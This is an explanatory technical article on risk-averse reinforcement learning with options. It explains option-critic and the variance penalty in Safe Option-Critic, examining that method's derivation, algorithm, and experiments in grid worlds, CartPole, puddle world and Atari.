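# Risk-averse reinforcement learning with options: penalising variance in the return

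## Options, returns and variance

Risk-averse reinforcement learning with options is a branch of machine learning in which agents act through multi-step actions and accept a lower average reward in exchange for more predictable results. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more numerical reward. Each multi-step action, or option, is a small policy with its own stopping rule (walking to a door, for instance) that a higher-level policy can choose as if it were a single action. Most reinforcement learning methods, with or without options, maximise the average total reward. A risk-averse method also accounts for how much the total varies between attempts, or how far it falls when the agent's model of its environment is wrong. Most research combining options and risk dates from 2016 to 2021, and much of it builds on option-critic, an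 architecture that learns options from reward alone.

### Returns, values and gradients

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

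The return is the discounted sum of rewards over one episode:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward loses about a tenth of its weight for every ten steps of delay. The environment and the policy may both be random, so two episodes from the same state can have different returns. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the mean return when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the mean return when the agent starts in $s$, takes action $a$, and then follows $\pi$.

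An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can still learn values from the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

The temporal-difference error is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value predicted before the step. A positive error means the step turned out better than expected, and the agent then raises $V(S_t)$ by a small fraction of the error. Once the values are right, the errors average zero, but where rewards or transitions are noisy, individual errors stay large however long the agent trains.

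Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They give it adjustable parameters $\theta$ and move these in the direction that raises the expected return $\rho$ from a start state. The policy gradient theorem supplies the direction:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \mu(s) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is how often the agent visits $s$, with later visits discounted. In each state, the policy update makes an action more likely in proportion to its value, and it gives more weight to the states that the agent visits most. An actor-critic method learns the values and the policy at the same time. The critic estimates values from TD errors, and the actor uses those values to update the policy.

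### Options and how they run

Nothing in a plain MDP lasts longer than one step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, looked for the smallest extension that would let an agent learn and plan with longer courses of action, and their answer was the option. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- an intra-option policy, the rule that picks primitive (single-step) actions while the option is running;
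- a termination function $\beta$, which gives the probability that the running option stops in a given state.

An option can, for example, dock a robot with its battery charger. The initiation set holds the states in which the charger is in sight, the intra-option policy steers the robot towards it, and the termination function equals 1 once the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. A primitive action is also an option, one that can start wherever the action is available and always stops after one step. An agent can therefore use the same rule to choose among long and short actions.

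The policy over options chooses which option to run. Under call-and-return execution, which most later work assumes, the option's intra-option policy then chooses every action until its termination function stops the option, and the policy over options chooses again. Viewed only at the moments when an option is chosen, this is a semi-Markov decision process, in which steps take varying amounts of time, so the older theory of such processes applies. Sutton and colleagues were more interested in what happens between those moments, because an option is also an ordinary policy that the agent can inspect, interrupt and improve.

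Multi-step options require extra bookkeeping because the current state no longer determines the agent's next action, which also depends on which option is running. The process becomes Markov again if the current state and the running option are treated as one enlarged state, called the state-option pair. This is why the pair appears in nearly every formula in this field.

### Option-critic

In much of the early work on finding options automatically, the agent first looked for useful subgoal states, such as doorways, and then learned a policy for reaching each one. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, used the gradient of the return to learn options without subgoals. The designer sets only the number of options, and the agent learns the intra-option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options together while it works on the task. The method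 assumes that every option can start in every state, so it does not use initiation sets.

Three linked value functions carry the derivation. Write $\omega$ for an option, $\pi_\omega$ for its intra-option policy with parameters $\theta$, $\beta_\omega$ for its termination function with parameters $\vartheta$, and $\pi_\Omega$ for the policy over options. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ while $\omega$ is running is

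$$Q_U(s,\omega,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, U(\omega,S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s,\, A_t = a\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the mean over the rewards and next states that can follow.

The quantity $U(\omega,s')$ is the value on arrival in $s'$ with $\omega$ still running, before chance has settled whether the option stops there:

$$U(\omega,s') = \bigl(1-\beta_\omega(s')\bigr)\, Q_\Omega(s',\omega) + \beta_\omega(s')\, V_\Omega(s')$$

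With probability $1-\beta_\omega(s')$ the option continues, and the value is $Q_\Omega(s',\omega)$, the average of $Q_U(s',\omega,a)$ over the actions that $\pi_\omega$ might take. With probability $\beta_\omega(s')$ the option stops, and the value is $V_\Omega(s')$, the average of $Q_\Omega(s',\omega')$ over the options that $\pi_\Omega$ might pick next. For example, if continuing is worth 40, choosing again is worth 44, and the option stops with probability 0.25, then the value on arrival in $s'$ is 41. Each further 0.1 of stopping probability adds 0.4.

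The gradient for the intra-option policies, from a starting pair $(s_0,\omega_0)$, is

$$\sum_{s,\omega,a} Q_U(s,\omega,a)\, \frac{\partial \pi_\omega(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, \mu_\Omega(s,\omega \mid s_0,\omega_0)$$

where $\mu_\Omega$ is the discounted count of visits to each state-option pair. Bacon and colleagues obtain it by differentiating $Q_\Omega$. The derivative splits into the direct effect of changing the action probabilities at the present pair and the same derivative at the next pair, and unrolling that recursion adds up the direct effects along the whole trajectory. The result is the ordinary policy gradient with state-option pairs in place of states, as *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), a follow-up on the cost of switching options, also points out. Since $Q_U$ includes everything that happens after the option has ended, an action earns credit for its effect on the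 entire task and not for reaching some local target.

For the termination functions, the gradient runs from the first state in which the option could stop, $s_1$:

$$-\sum_{s',\omega} \mu_\Omega(s',\omega \mid s_1,\omega_0)\, \frac{\partial \beta_\omega(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\, A_\Omega(s',\omega), \qquad A_\Omega(s',\omega) = Q_\Omega(s',\omega) - V_\Omega(s')$$

The advantage $A_\Omega$ measures how much better it is to carry on with the current option than to choose again. The update lowers the chance of stopping when the advantage is positive, which makes the option longer, and raises it when the advantage is negative. In the small example above the advantage is $-4$, so the option becomes more likely to stop. The formula needs the minus sign in front because differentiating $U$ with respect to $\beta$ gives $V_\Omega - Q_\Omega$, which is $-A_\Omega$. *Discovering Temporal Structure*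 (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a long overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, prints the formula without the sign.

In the tabular version, one step of learning goes as follows. The agent takes an action and observes the reward and the next state. The critic computes the TD error

$$\delta = r + \gamma\bigl(1-\beta_\omega(s')\bigr)Q_\Omega(s',\omega) + \gamma\beta_\omega(s')\max_{\omega'}Q_\Omega(s',\omega') - Q_U(s,\omega,a)$$

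and shifts $Q_U(s,\omega,a)$ by a fraction of it. The actor then makes a smaller update to the intra-option policy and the termination function along the two gradients. Last, the agent draws at random whether the option stops, and if it does, picks a new one. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, later built their risk term, controllability, on the variance of a TD error of this kind.

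In the four-rooms grid, a small maze of rooms joined by doorways, Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. Averaged over 350 training runs, option-critic recovered faster than two agents without options. With eight options, it also beat the published scores of DQN, the standard deep-learning agent of the time, on three of four Atari games. However, the options became shorter during training. This follows from the formula. When the policy over options simply picks the best option, $V_\Omega$ is the largest of the $Q_\Omega$ values, so no option can have a positive advantage and the gradient never lengthens an option. In the Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues therefore added a margin of 0.01 to the advantage, which favours continuing the current option when two options are nearly equal in value.

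### Where option learning stands

Options that shrink during training have remained a problem since the margin was introduced. Klissarov and colleagues describe two ways in which options learned from reward degenerate: either every option lasts a single step, or one option runs through all episodes. The deliberation cost in *When Waiting is not an Option* justifies the margin theoretically as a penalty for switching, but someone still has to choose its size for each environment, and the overview lists a general solution as an open problem. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) is still motivated by the same problem, that training may end with options that stop at nearly every step.

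Liu and Jing (2026) make a sharper criticism in *When Do Options Help?*. On the four-rooms grid, where option-critic reaches the goal faster the more options it has, they forced every option to stop after each step, which removes temporal extension. Extra options still helped. With a reward of −1 per step, the expected number of steps to the goal fell from 962.5 with one option to 117.4 with eight under learned termination, and from 963.2 to 122.5 under forced termination. In the original task, which gives a reward only at the goal, learned termination shortened the path relative to forced termination by 12 to 24 per cent with two options, but lengthened it by 11 to 37 per cent with eight.

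Liu and Jing attribute the benefit of extra options to poor exploration by the intra-option policies. In many states, an option settles on the first action that looked good and never revises it. Extra options help because all eight are less likely to have settled on a bad action in the same state. When Liu and Jing mixed random actions into the second half of training, a single option improved from 306.7 expected steps to 55.4. Their strongest evidence comes from one small grid with exact tables of values, and in their two neural-network environments, neither learned nor forced termination was consistently better. These results therefore don't establish that temporal extension never helps. But they do mean that better performance with options is not enough to show that long actions are the cause, including in risk-averse agents built on option-critic.

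Options have done better where designers supply more structure. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 30 billion frames of the dungeon game NetHack and clearly surpassed agents without options. They note that earlier hierarchical agents typically trained on millions of samples. In most of their experiments, each option had its own predefined reward function and the higher-level policy chose how long an option should run, so the result provides little evidence about options learned from the task reward alone. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the option-critic theorems to neural networks that route each input to a few of many sub-networks. All of these methods aim to maximise expected reward. The overview lists safety as one of several extensions of option-critic and cites a later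 version of Safe Option-Critic.

### Why an average hides the spread

Take an agent that must reach a goal worth 50, with a discount factor of 0.99, and give it two options, one for each route. The short route takes 10 steps. Its fifth reward is pure noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 15; every other reward before the goal is zero. The long route takes 12 steps and has no noise at all. The goal reward arrives on the last step, after 9 discounts on the short route and 11 on the long one, so the mean returns are

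$$50 \times 0.99^{9} = 45.68 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 50 \times 0.99^{11} = 44.77$$

The noisy reward is discounted 4 times. Multiplying a reward by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so the return variance of the short route is $0.99^{8} \times 15^2 = 207.6$, a standard deviation of about 14.4. The return variance of the long route is 0.

Option-critic favours the short route, and would favour it equally if the standard deviation were 1,500, because both gradients depend on the rewards only through $Q_U$, $Q_\Omega$ and $V_\Omega$. These are all means, so zero-mean noise does not change them. The noise does affect individual TD errors, which makes learning slower and less steady, but the value estimates are meant to average it out. With enough data, the agent learns that the short route's expected return is 0.91 higher, but not how much its returns vary.

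The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[G] - \psi\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

The penalty weight $\psi$ sets how much expected return the agent will give up to reduce variance by one unit. The short route scores $45.68 - 207.6\,\psi$, and the long route scores 44.77 for any $\psi$. They tie at $\psi = 0.909/207.6$, or about 0.0044, and the long route scores higher above that.

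That threshold looks small because variance is measured in squared units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten increases the gap between the means tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so the switch happens at 0.00044. A penalty weight taken from another task is therefore uninformative without the scale of the rewards. The weight can also be too large. If the long route is closed and the agent can stand still for a guaranteed return of 0, any weight above 0.22 makes standing still the better choice, even though the short route returns nearly 46 on average.

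As a measure of risk, variance also treats a return 15 above the mean the same as one 15 below it. Some later methods measure only the worst outcomes, for example with CVaR, the average outcome in the worst fraction of cases.

### Outcome randomness and model uncertainty

The noise on the short route is part of the environment, so an agent's returns there would vary even if it had a perfect model of the MDP. This is outcome randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from not knowing the environment's true parameters. Unlike outcome randomness, it can be reduced with more data.

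Suppose the goal at the end of the long route is worth either 40 or 60, and the agent considers each equally likely. The mean return is still 44.77. The agent is uncertain only because it doesn't know the goal's value, which it would learn in one trip. Every episode on that route would bring the same return, so the return variance, measured over episodes in the one real environment, is still 0. Penalising that variance would not discourage the agent from taking the long route.

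In the abstract of Safe Option-Critic, Jain and colleagues describe their objective as a trade-off between maximising the expected return and minimising "the effect of model uncertainty in the return". "Model" here seems to mean the environment's own probabilities, not the agent's knowledge of them. In the body of the paper, they state that they deal with the inherent randomness of rewards and transitions, and they assign imperfect knowledge of the environment to a separate literature on robust MDPs. A reader who relies on the abstract could therefore wrongly expect the penalty to protect against imperfect knowledge of the environment.

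A standard identity from probability, the law of total variance, keeps the two apart. For any random quantity $X$ with finite variance and any other random quantity $Y$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid Y)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X \mid Y]\bigr)$$

The first term is the average variance that remains once $Y$ is known, and the second is the variance of the mean as $Y$ changes. If the agent chooses between the original two routes by tossing a fair coin, and $Y$ is the result, the first term is half of 207.6, or 103.8. The second is only 0.2 because the two routes have similar means.

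Let $X$ be the return and $Y$ the unknown environment. The first term is then outcome randomness, averaged over the environments the agent thinks possible, and the second is model uncertainty. For the long route with the doubtful goal, outcome randomness is 0 and model uncertainty is $(0.99^{11} \times 10)^2$, about 80.2. For the short route, whose goal is known to be worth 50, outcome randomness is 207.6 and model uncertainty is 0. An agent can reduce model uncertainty by exploring, but it has to behave differently to reduce outcome randomness.

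The same law also breaks up the return variance step by step. Fix the environment and the policy, and let $Y$ be the next reward together with the next state. Because the process is Markov,

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_t \mid S_t = s) = \mathrm{Var}(\delta_t \mid S_t = s) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(G_{t+1} \mid S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\bigr]$$

provided that the value function inside the TD error is exact. The variance of the return from a state is thus the variance of the next TD error plus the discounted variance of everything after it. With options the identity holds for state-option pairs, with the TD error taken between one pair and the next. On the short route the TD error is zero at every step but the fifth, where it equals the noise and has variance 225. Four applications of the factor $\gamma^2$ carry that back to the start as $0.99^8 \times 225$, which is again 207.6.

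## Safe Option-Critic: penalising variance in the TD error

Safe Option-Critic penalises the variance of the next TD error but not the variance of everything after it, which is the other part of the return variance. Jain and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2018 and published a revised version in *The Knowledge Engineering Review* in 2021. The two versions define the TD error differently, which changes what the penalty measures.

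### Controllability as an exploration bonus

The risk term comes from a method for exploring safely. In *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, Gehring and Precup (2013) called a state controllable if the agent can predict the effects of its actions there. They measured this by the average size of the TD error:

$$C_\pi(s,a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\,|\delta_t|\;\big|\;S_t=s,\,A_t=a\,\bigr]$$

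Controllability is 0 where every outcome is predictable and negative elsewhere. Gehring and Precup preferred the absolute error to the variance because a few extreme values can dominate a variance, and TD errors are very noisy while the agent is learning its values. The agent learns $C$ from TD errors that it computes anyway. It picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + k\,C(s,a)$, where the weight $k$ sets how cautious it is. The $C$ term affects the choice of action but isn't included in the value estimates, so a designer can lower $k$ later and let the agent move towards the policy with the best average return.

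One test used an 18 × 18 grid with slippery patches. An ordinary step gave a reward of −1, while leaving a slippery cell gave a random reward between −12 and 10, with the same average. Agents with the bonus learned faster and had less variable returns than agents without it. The bonus also sped up learning in a simulated helicopter that had to hover in gusty wind. Agents with a very large weight on the bonus improved fastest at first but ended with a worse policy, because they had become too cautious to explore.

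Gehring and Precup attribute the faster learning partly to reduced noise. An agent that stays out of noisy areas makes less noisy updates to its values, and more data from those areas would not improve its estimates. They also point out that a large TD error can come from randomness in the environment or from a value the agent has not yet learned. Early in training, the bonus therefore keeps the agent close to states it already knows. Some exploration methods use the same signal with the opposite sign. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024), for instance, trains a separate network to seek out large TD errors because they indicate transitions the agent might learn from.

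### The objective and its gradients

Jain and colleagues moved controllability from state-action pairs to state-option pairs. They also replaced the absolute error with the squared error, which gives up the protection against extreme values:

$$C(s,\omega) = -\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta_t \mid s,\omega) = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta_t^2 \mid s,\omega\bigr]$$

The second equality holds only if the TD error averages zero, as it does once the critic's values are right.

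The larger change is that controllability becomes part of the objective. Write $\kappa$ for the distribution of the state-option pairs in which episodes begin. The agent maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{(s_0,\omega_0)\sim\kappa}\bigl[\,Q_\Omega(s_0,\omega_0) + \psi\, C(s_0,\omega_0)\,\bigr]$$

The value $Q_\Omega(s_0,\omega_0)$ covers the whole episode, but controllability counts only at the initial pair.

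To find the gradient, Jain and colleagues use this TD error in the 2021 version:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid S_t,A_t)\,U(\omega,s') - Q_U(S_t,\omega,A_t)$$

Changing the policy parameters $\theta$ changes $U$ and $Q_U$. By the definition of $Q_U$, however, the two changes cancel, so the derivative of $\delta_t$ is zero. The only remaining way for $\theta$ to affect the penalty is through the probabilities of the first action. The gradient for the intra-option policies is then option-critic's own gradient with one extra term:

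$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial Q_\Omega(s_0,\omega_0)}{\partial\theta} \;-\; \psi\sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_{\omega_0}(a \mid s_0)}{\partial\theta}\,\delta(s_0,\omega_0,a)^2$$

The extra term shifts probability away from first actions with large squared errors.

The penalty also drops out of the gradient for the termination parameters, because they do not affect the first action either. The termination update is therefore the same as in option-critic. Jain and colleagues interpret this to mean that safety is handled within each option by its intra-option policy, so when an option terminates, the agent only needs to consider which option has the highest expected return.

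The penalty can change only how an option acts, so the policy over options still compares a noisy option with a quiet one by their mean returns. In the earlier example, the policy over options chooses between the short noisy route and the long quiet one, so no value of $\psi$ would change that choice.

### The algorithm step by step

Algorithm 1 in the 2021 version is for tables of values. One episode runs as follows.

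1. The agent starts in $s_0$ and draws an option $\omega_0$ from the policy over options.
2. It draws an action from the running option's policy and observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It computes the TD error $\delta$ with option-critic's formula, or as $r - Q_U(s,\omega,a)$ if the episode has ended.
4. On the first step, it stores the initial pair, the first action $a_0$ and the squared error $\hat\delta = \delta^2$. If it later returns to the same state with the same option running, it overwrites $a_0$ and $\hat\delta$ with the latest ones.
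5. The critic moves $Q_U(s,\omega,a)$ by a fraction of $\delta$.
6. The actor updates the intra-option policies:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_\theta\Bigl\{\frac{\partial\log\pi_\omega(a \mid s)}{\partial\theta}\bigl(Q_U(s,\omega,a)-Q_\Omega(s,\omega)\bigr) - \psi\,\frac{\partial\log\pi_{\omega_0}(a_0 \mid s_0)}{\partial\theta}\,\hat\delta\Bigr\}$$

7. The actor updates the termination function exactly as in option-critic.
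8. The agent draws whether the option stops and, if it does, picks a new one. It then returns to step 2 until the episode ends.

Only step 4 and the last term in step 6 are new, so the method needs almost no extra memory or computation. A squared error is never negative, so the new term can only make the stored first action less likely. Actions with small errors gain probability only because actions with larger errors lose more.

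### The defined and the sampled TD error

The cancellation that makes the gradient so simple also removes most of what the penalty should measure. $Q_U(s,\omega,a)$ equals the expected reward $r(s,a)$ plus the discounted average of $U$ over the next states. Substituting this into the TD error of the 2021 version leaves

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} - r(S_t,A_t)$$

Controllability at the start is then minus the variance of the first reward, averaged over the actions the option might take. The derivative of $\delta_t$ is indeed zero, because $\delta_t$ no longer depends on the policy. But Jain and colleagues describe the penalty as a constraint on uncertainty in the value function, and the variance of a single reward is a much narrower measure. On the short route in the earlier example, the noise comes with the fifth reward, so the penalty at the start is 0, although the return variance is 207.6.

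In the 2018 preprint, Jain and colleagues used the expected reward $r(s,a)$ where the journal version uses the actual reward $R_{t+1}$. This makes both the TD error and controllability zero in every state.

Jain and colleagues' intuition is that the first TD error should reflect the whole return because the value estimates keep changing as the agent sees new rewards along its path, and the squared error captures these changes. This can happen during training, but once the values have settled, the first TD error carries no information about later noise.

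Taken literally, the 2021 objective can also favour bad behaviour. In the four-rooms experiment below, reaching the goal gives a reward of 50 and an ordinary move gives 0. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.85 and in each of the other three with probability 0.05. Suppose an episode starts next to the goal. Stepping towards the goal gives 50 with probability 0.85, so the reward variance is $50^2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 = 318.75$. Stepping onto a frozen cell, which gives a random reward with standard deviation 15, has a variance of only about $0.85 \times 15^2 = 191$. The objective therefore penalises stepping towards the goal more than stepping onto the frozen cell. If the cells around the start have values of about 49, then at $\psi = 0.1$ the agent scores about 18 for heading straight to the goal and about 37 for first stepping in another direction.

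Algorithm 1 avoids this result because it does not compute the TD error that the derivation uses. Step 3 takes the value of the state that the agent actually reached, not the average over all possible next states:

$$\tilde\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,U(\omega,S_{t+1}) - Q_U(S_t,\omega,A_t)$$

Next to the goal, the agent either receives 50 and the episode ends, or it receives nothing and stands in a cell worth about 49. These outcomes are worth nearly the same, so the variance of $\tilde\delta$ is only about 0.3. A step onto a frozen cell still has a variance of about 191. Unlike the defined error, the sampled error therefore distinguishes the hazard from the goal.

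The derivation, however, does not hold for the sampled error. The value of the state actually reached and the average over possible next states respond differently to a change in $\theta$, so they no longer cancel. The gradient of the expected squared error gains a second part:

$$2\gamma\sum_a \pi_{\omega_0}(a \mid s_0)\;\mathrm{Cov}\Bigl(\tilde\delta,\;\frac{\partial U(\omega_0,S_1)}{\partial\theta}\;\Big|\;s_0,a\Bigr)$$

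Algorithm 1 leaves this covariance out. Suppose chance determines whether the agent's first move lands it in a good cell or a bad one. The agent could reduce the variance by choosing a less noisy first move, or by learning to act better in the bad cell, which narrows the gap between the two outcomes. The omitted term would encourage the second improvement. The gradient for the termination function should include a similar covariance, since stopping an option in the bad cell might also narrow the gap. The claim that the penalty leaves termination unchanged therefore holds for the defined TD error, but not in general for the one the agent uses.

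Errors in the critic also add to the penalty. While the critic's values are still wrong, the TD error does not average zero, and its mean square is its variance plus the square of its mean. For example, if the agent again starts next to the goal and the critic's values all begin at 0, the TD error is 50 the first time the agent steps into the goal, and the penalty term is $0.1 \times 2{,}500 = 250$. With the critic step size of 0.5 that Jain and colleagues chose for this experiment, the estimated value of the step rises to 25, so the reward side of the update is at most 25. The penalty is larger, so the update makes the successful action less likely. The effect fades as the critic learns, but early in training the penalty also discourages actions that turn out better than the critic predicted.

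### From the first step to the rest of the episode

Jain and colleagues list as a limitation that they apply controllability only to the initial state-option pair, and they suggest extending it to every pair along the trajectory. Yet in the four-rooms environment, their trained agents avoid frozen cells far from where they started.

Random starting positions explain part of this. An episode can begin anywhere except at the goal, so some begin beside the frozen cells, where the penalty discourages stepping onto them. An option applies what it learns about a cell whenever it passes through that cell. Avoidance can also spread backwards without any further penalty. If the option turns away at the edge of the frozen cells, the trip through that hallway takes longer and its value falls. From cells further back, the agent then begins to favour the other hallway because its expected return is higher.

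The effect is weak, though, in the cells the agent visits most. The value part of the gradient includes every visit to a cell, whereas the penalty includes only the episodes that start there. The usual four-rooms grid has 104 open cells. If a quarter of all episodes pass through a cell beside the ice and 1 in 104 starts there, then, ignoring discounting, the effective penalty weight at that cell is 0.1 × 4/104, or about 0.004. Multiplied by a variance of 191, this gives a penalty of about 0.7 points, less than the roughly 0.9 points lost by taking two extra steps. The formal objective could therefore change the choice between two hallways of similar length but would rarely justify a long detour.

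Step 6 of the algorithm subtracts the stored penalty on every time step, although the gradient contains it only once per episode. An episode of 20 steps applies the same squared error 20 times, and one that runs to the 500-step limit applies it 500 times, unless the agent returns to the initial pair and overwrites the stored error. This repetition roughly offsets the dilution, but unintentionally. It also makes the effective penalty weight depend on the length of the episode, so a first action that leads to a long episode loses more probability than an equally noisy one that leads to a short episode. Neither version of the paper derives or mentions this effect.

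### Experiments in four rooms, CartPole and puddle world

In the 2021 four-rooms test, Jain and colleagues placed a patch of frozen cells in one of the hallways. Moving onto a frozen cell gave a random reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 15, so these cells added noise without lowering the average reward. The agents had four options and a discount factor of 0.99. Jain and colleagues trained 50 agents from scratch with $\psi = 0.1$ and 50 with $\psi = 0$, which is plain option-critic, for 500 episodes each.

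The agents with the penalty had a lower standard deviation in their returns and in the sum of absolute TD errors over an episode. Both figures measure the spread across training runs, not across repeated episodes of one trained agent. In 80 test trials, the agents without the penalty used the two hallways about equally, while the penalised ones mostly took the hallway without ice. Sample trajectories show the same contrast. Each option had learned to avoid the ice from some parts of the grid, but none did so from every part. The agents switched between options in much the same way with or without the penalty.

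The test-trial result is the best evidence that the method changes behaviour as intended. It doesn't show that the penalty would outweigh a substantial loss of return, because plain option-critic already used the hallways about equally often.

The main comparison also changes more than the penalty. Jain and colleagues tuned the step sizes separately for each method:

| Environment | Agent | Critic step size | Intra-option policy step size | Termination step size |
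|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | ψ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Four rooms | ψ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Puddle world | ψ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Puddle world | ψ = 0.015 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Tuning each method separately is a fair way to compare the complete methods, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from $\psi$, because the penalised critic learns five times as fast in both environments.

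In the preprint, Jain and colleagues used a less noisy version of four rooms, with noise drawn uniformly from −15 to 15 (a variance of 75 instead of 225). They set $\psi = 0.05$ and averaged 200 training runs of 600 episodes. The spread of returns fell there too, so the effect does not depend on one noise distribution or penalty weight. The two agents again differed in their step sizes for the critic and the termination function.

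The preprint also includes CartPole, in which the agent earns 1 point for each step that it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. With four options and $\psi = 0.25$, the agents learned faster and with less spread over 50 runs. Risk reduction, the penalty's stated purpose, does not easily explain this result, because CartPole has a constant reward and deterministic physics, so there is no outcome randomness to avoid once an episode has begun. Any TD errors must come from the critic, which in this experiment received the pole's position and speed only in coarse bins. The penalty may instead have helped by keeping the agent in states whose values it could predict, as Gehring and Precup's bonus does early in training.

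In the journal version, puddle world replaces CartPole. The agent moves across a unit square in steps of 0.05, with some random drift, and receives a reward of 50 for coming close to one corner. A square puddle in the middle, with sides of 0.4, gives random rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 8. The agents had two options, and an episode could last 5,000 steps. Over 50 training runs, $\psi = 0.015$ gave a smaller spread of returns and fewer visits to the puddle than $\psi = 0$.

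The definition of controllability does not explain that result either. Jain and colleagues write that the agent receives the noisy reward when it moves *from* the puddle. If their code does the same, an agent that starts in the puddle faces the same noise whatever it does, and one that starts outside faces none on its first step. In each case the noise penalty is the same for every action, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one. Fluctuations in the critic's value estimates may again explain the result. Noisy rewards keep the estimates inside the puddle changing, so a step into the puddle produces a larger TD error than a step along its edge. Gehring and Precup's agents learned to avoid slippery cells, which also gave their noisy rewards when the agent left them.

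### Why the highest mean came with a penalty

Jain and colleagues also varied $\psi$ in four rooms with everything else fixed. A weight of 0.1 reduced the variance of the return and gave the highest mean of all the weights they tried. A pure trade-off between mean and variance would not produce this, because no penalised agent can achieve a higher mean than an agent that has fully maximised it. So, unless the difference is due to chance, the agents without a penalty had not found their best policy after 500 episodes, which leaves the question of why the penalised agents came closer to theirs.

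The agent gave up little return by avoiding the ice here, because the ice doesn't lower the average reward and the other hallway is often about as short. This explains why the return didn't fall, but not why it would rise.

Gehring and Precup's argument about noise can account for a gain. A critic with a constant step size $\alpha$ never averages noise away completely. If each target has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of

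$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}}$$

With $\sigma = 15$, the typical error in the value estimates is 3.4 points at a step size of 0.1 and 8.7 points at 0.5. A detour of two steps changes the expected return by only about 0.9. Near the ice, an agent therefore chooses between actions using estimates whose errors are several times larger than the differences in expected return it needs to detect. The estimates are much less noisy for an agent that stays away from the ice.

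The formula also shows how the comparison might favour the penalty. Jain and colleagues do not report the step sizes they held fixed while varying $\psi$. If they used the values tuned for $\psi = 0.1$, the agents without a penalty used a critic step size of 0.5 on the ice, which is much too large for them.

Better exploration is another possible explanation, since Liu and Jing found that options in this grid tend to settle too early on one action. The penalty term in Safe Option-Critic always lowers the probability of the stored first action. It could therefore stop options from repeating bad actions in the cells where episodes start, even in cells without noise, as long as the critic's errors there are not yet zero. Replacing the squared TD error with a random number of similar size would test this explanation, and comparing all weights with the same well-chosen step sizes would test the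 noise explanation, but Jain and colleagues ran neither experiment.

### Atari games

For the Atari games, Jain and colleagues added the variance penalty to asynchronous advantage option-critic (A2OC), a version of option-critic that trains a neural network on several copies of a game at once and slightly penalises switching options. They used four options, 16 parallel copies and 80 million frames of training, then tested the trained agents on 100 games. The table gives the mean score, with the standard deviation across games in brackets.

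| Penalty weight ψ | Ms. Pacman | Amidar | Q*Bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain A2OC) | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the penalty improves on plain A2OC in all three games. With the best weight for each game, the mean is 19 per cent higher in Ms. Pacman, 22 per cent higher in Amidar and 5 per cent higher in Q\*Bert. The standard deviation falls by 21 per cent in Ms. Pacman and 45 per cent in Q\*Bert but rises slightly in Amidar. (They write that the variance in Q\*Bert almost halves. It is the standard deviation that does so; the variance falls by 70 per cent.)

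No single weight improves the mean in all three games. A weight of 0.10 lowers the mean score in Q\*Bert by 14 per cent, and 0.05 lowers it in Amidar by 25 per cent. Some improvement is also likely by luck, because the best of four weights was chosen for each game using the same scores that appear in the comparison. The spread doesn't shrink steadily as the weight grows. In Ms. Pacman it is larger at 0.05 and 0.25 than with no penalty at all. In Q\*Bert it falls at 0.05 and returns almost to its original level at 0.10. It is far smaller from 0.15 on, but by then the agent hardly scores, which leaves little room for its scores to vary.

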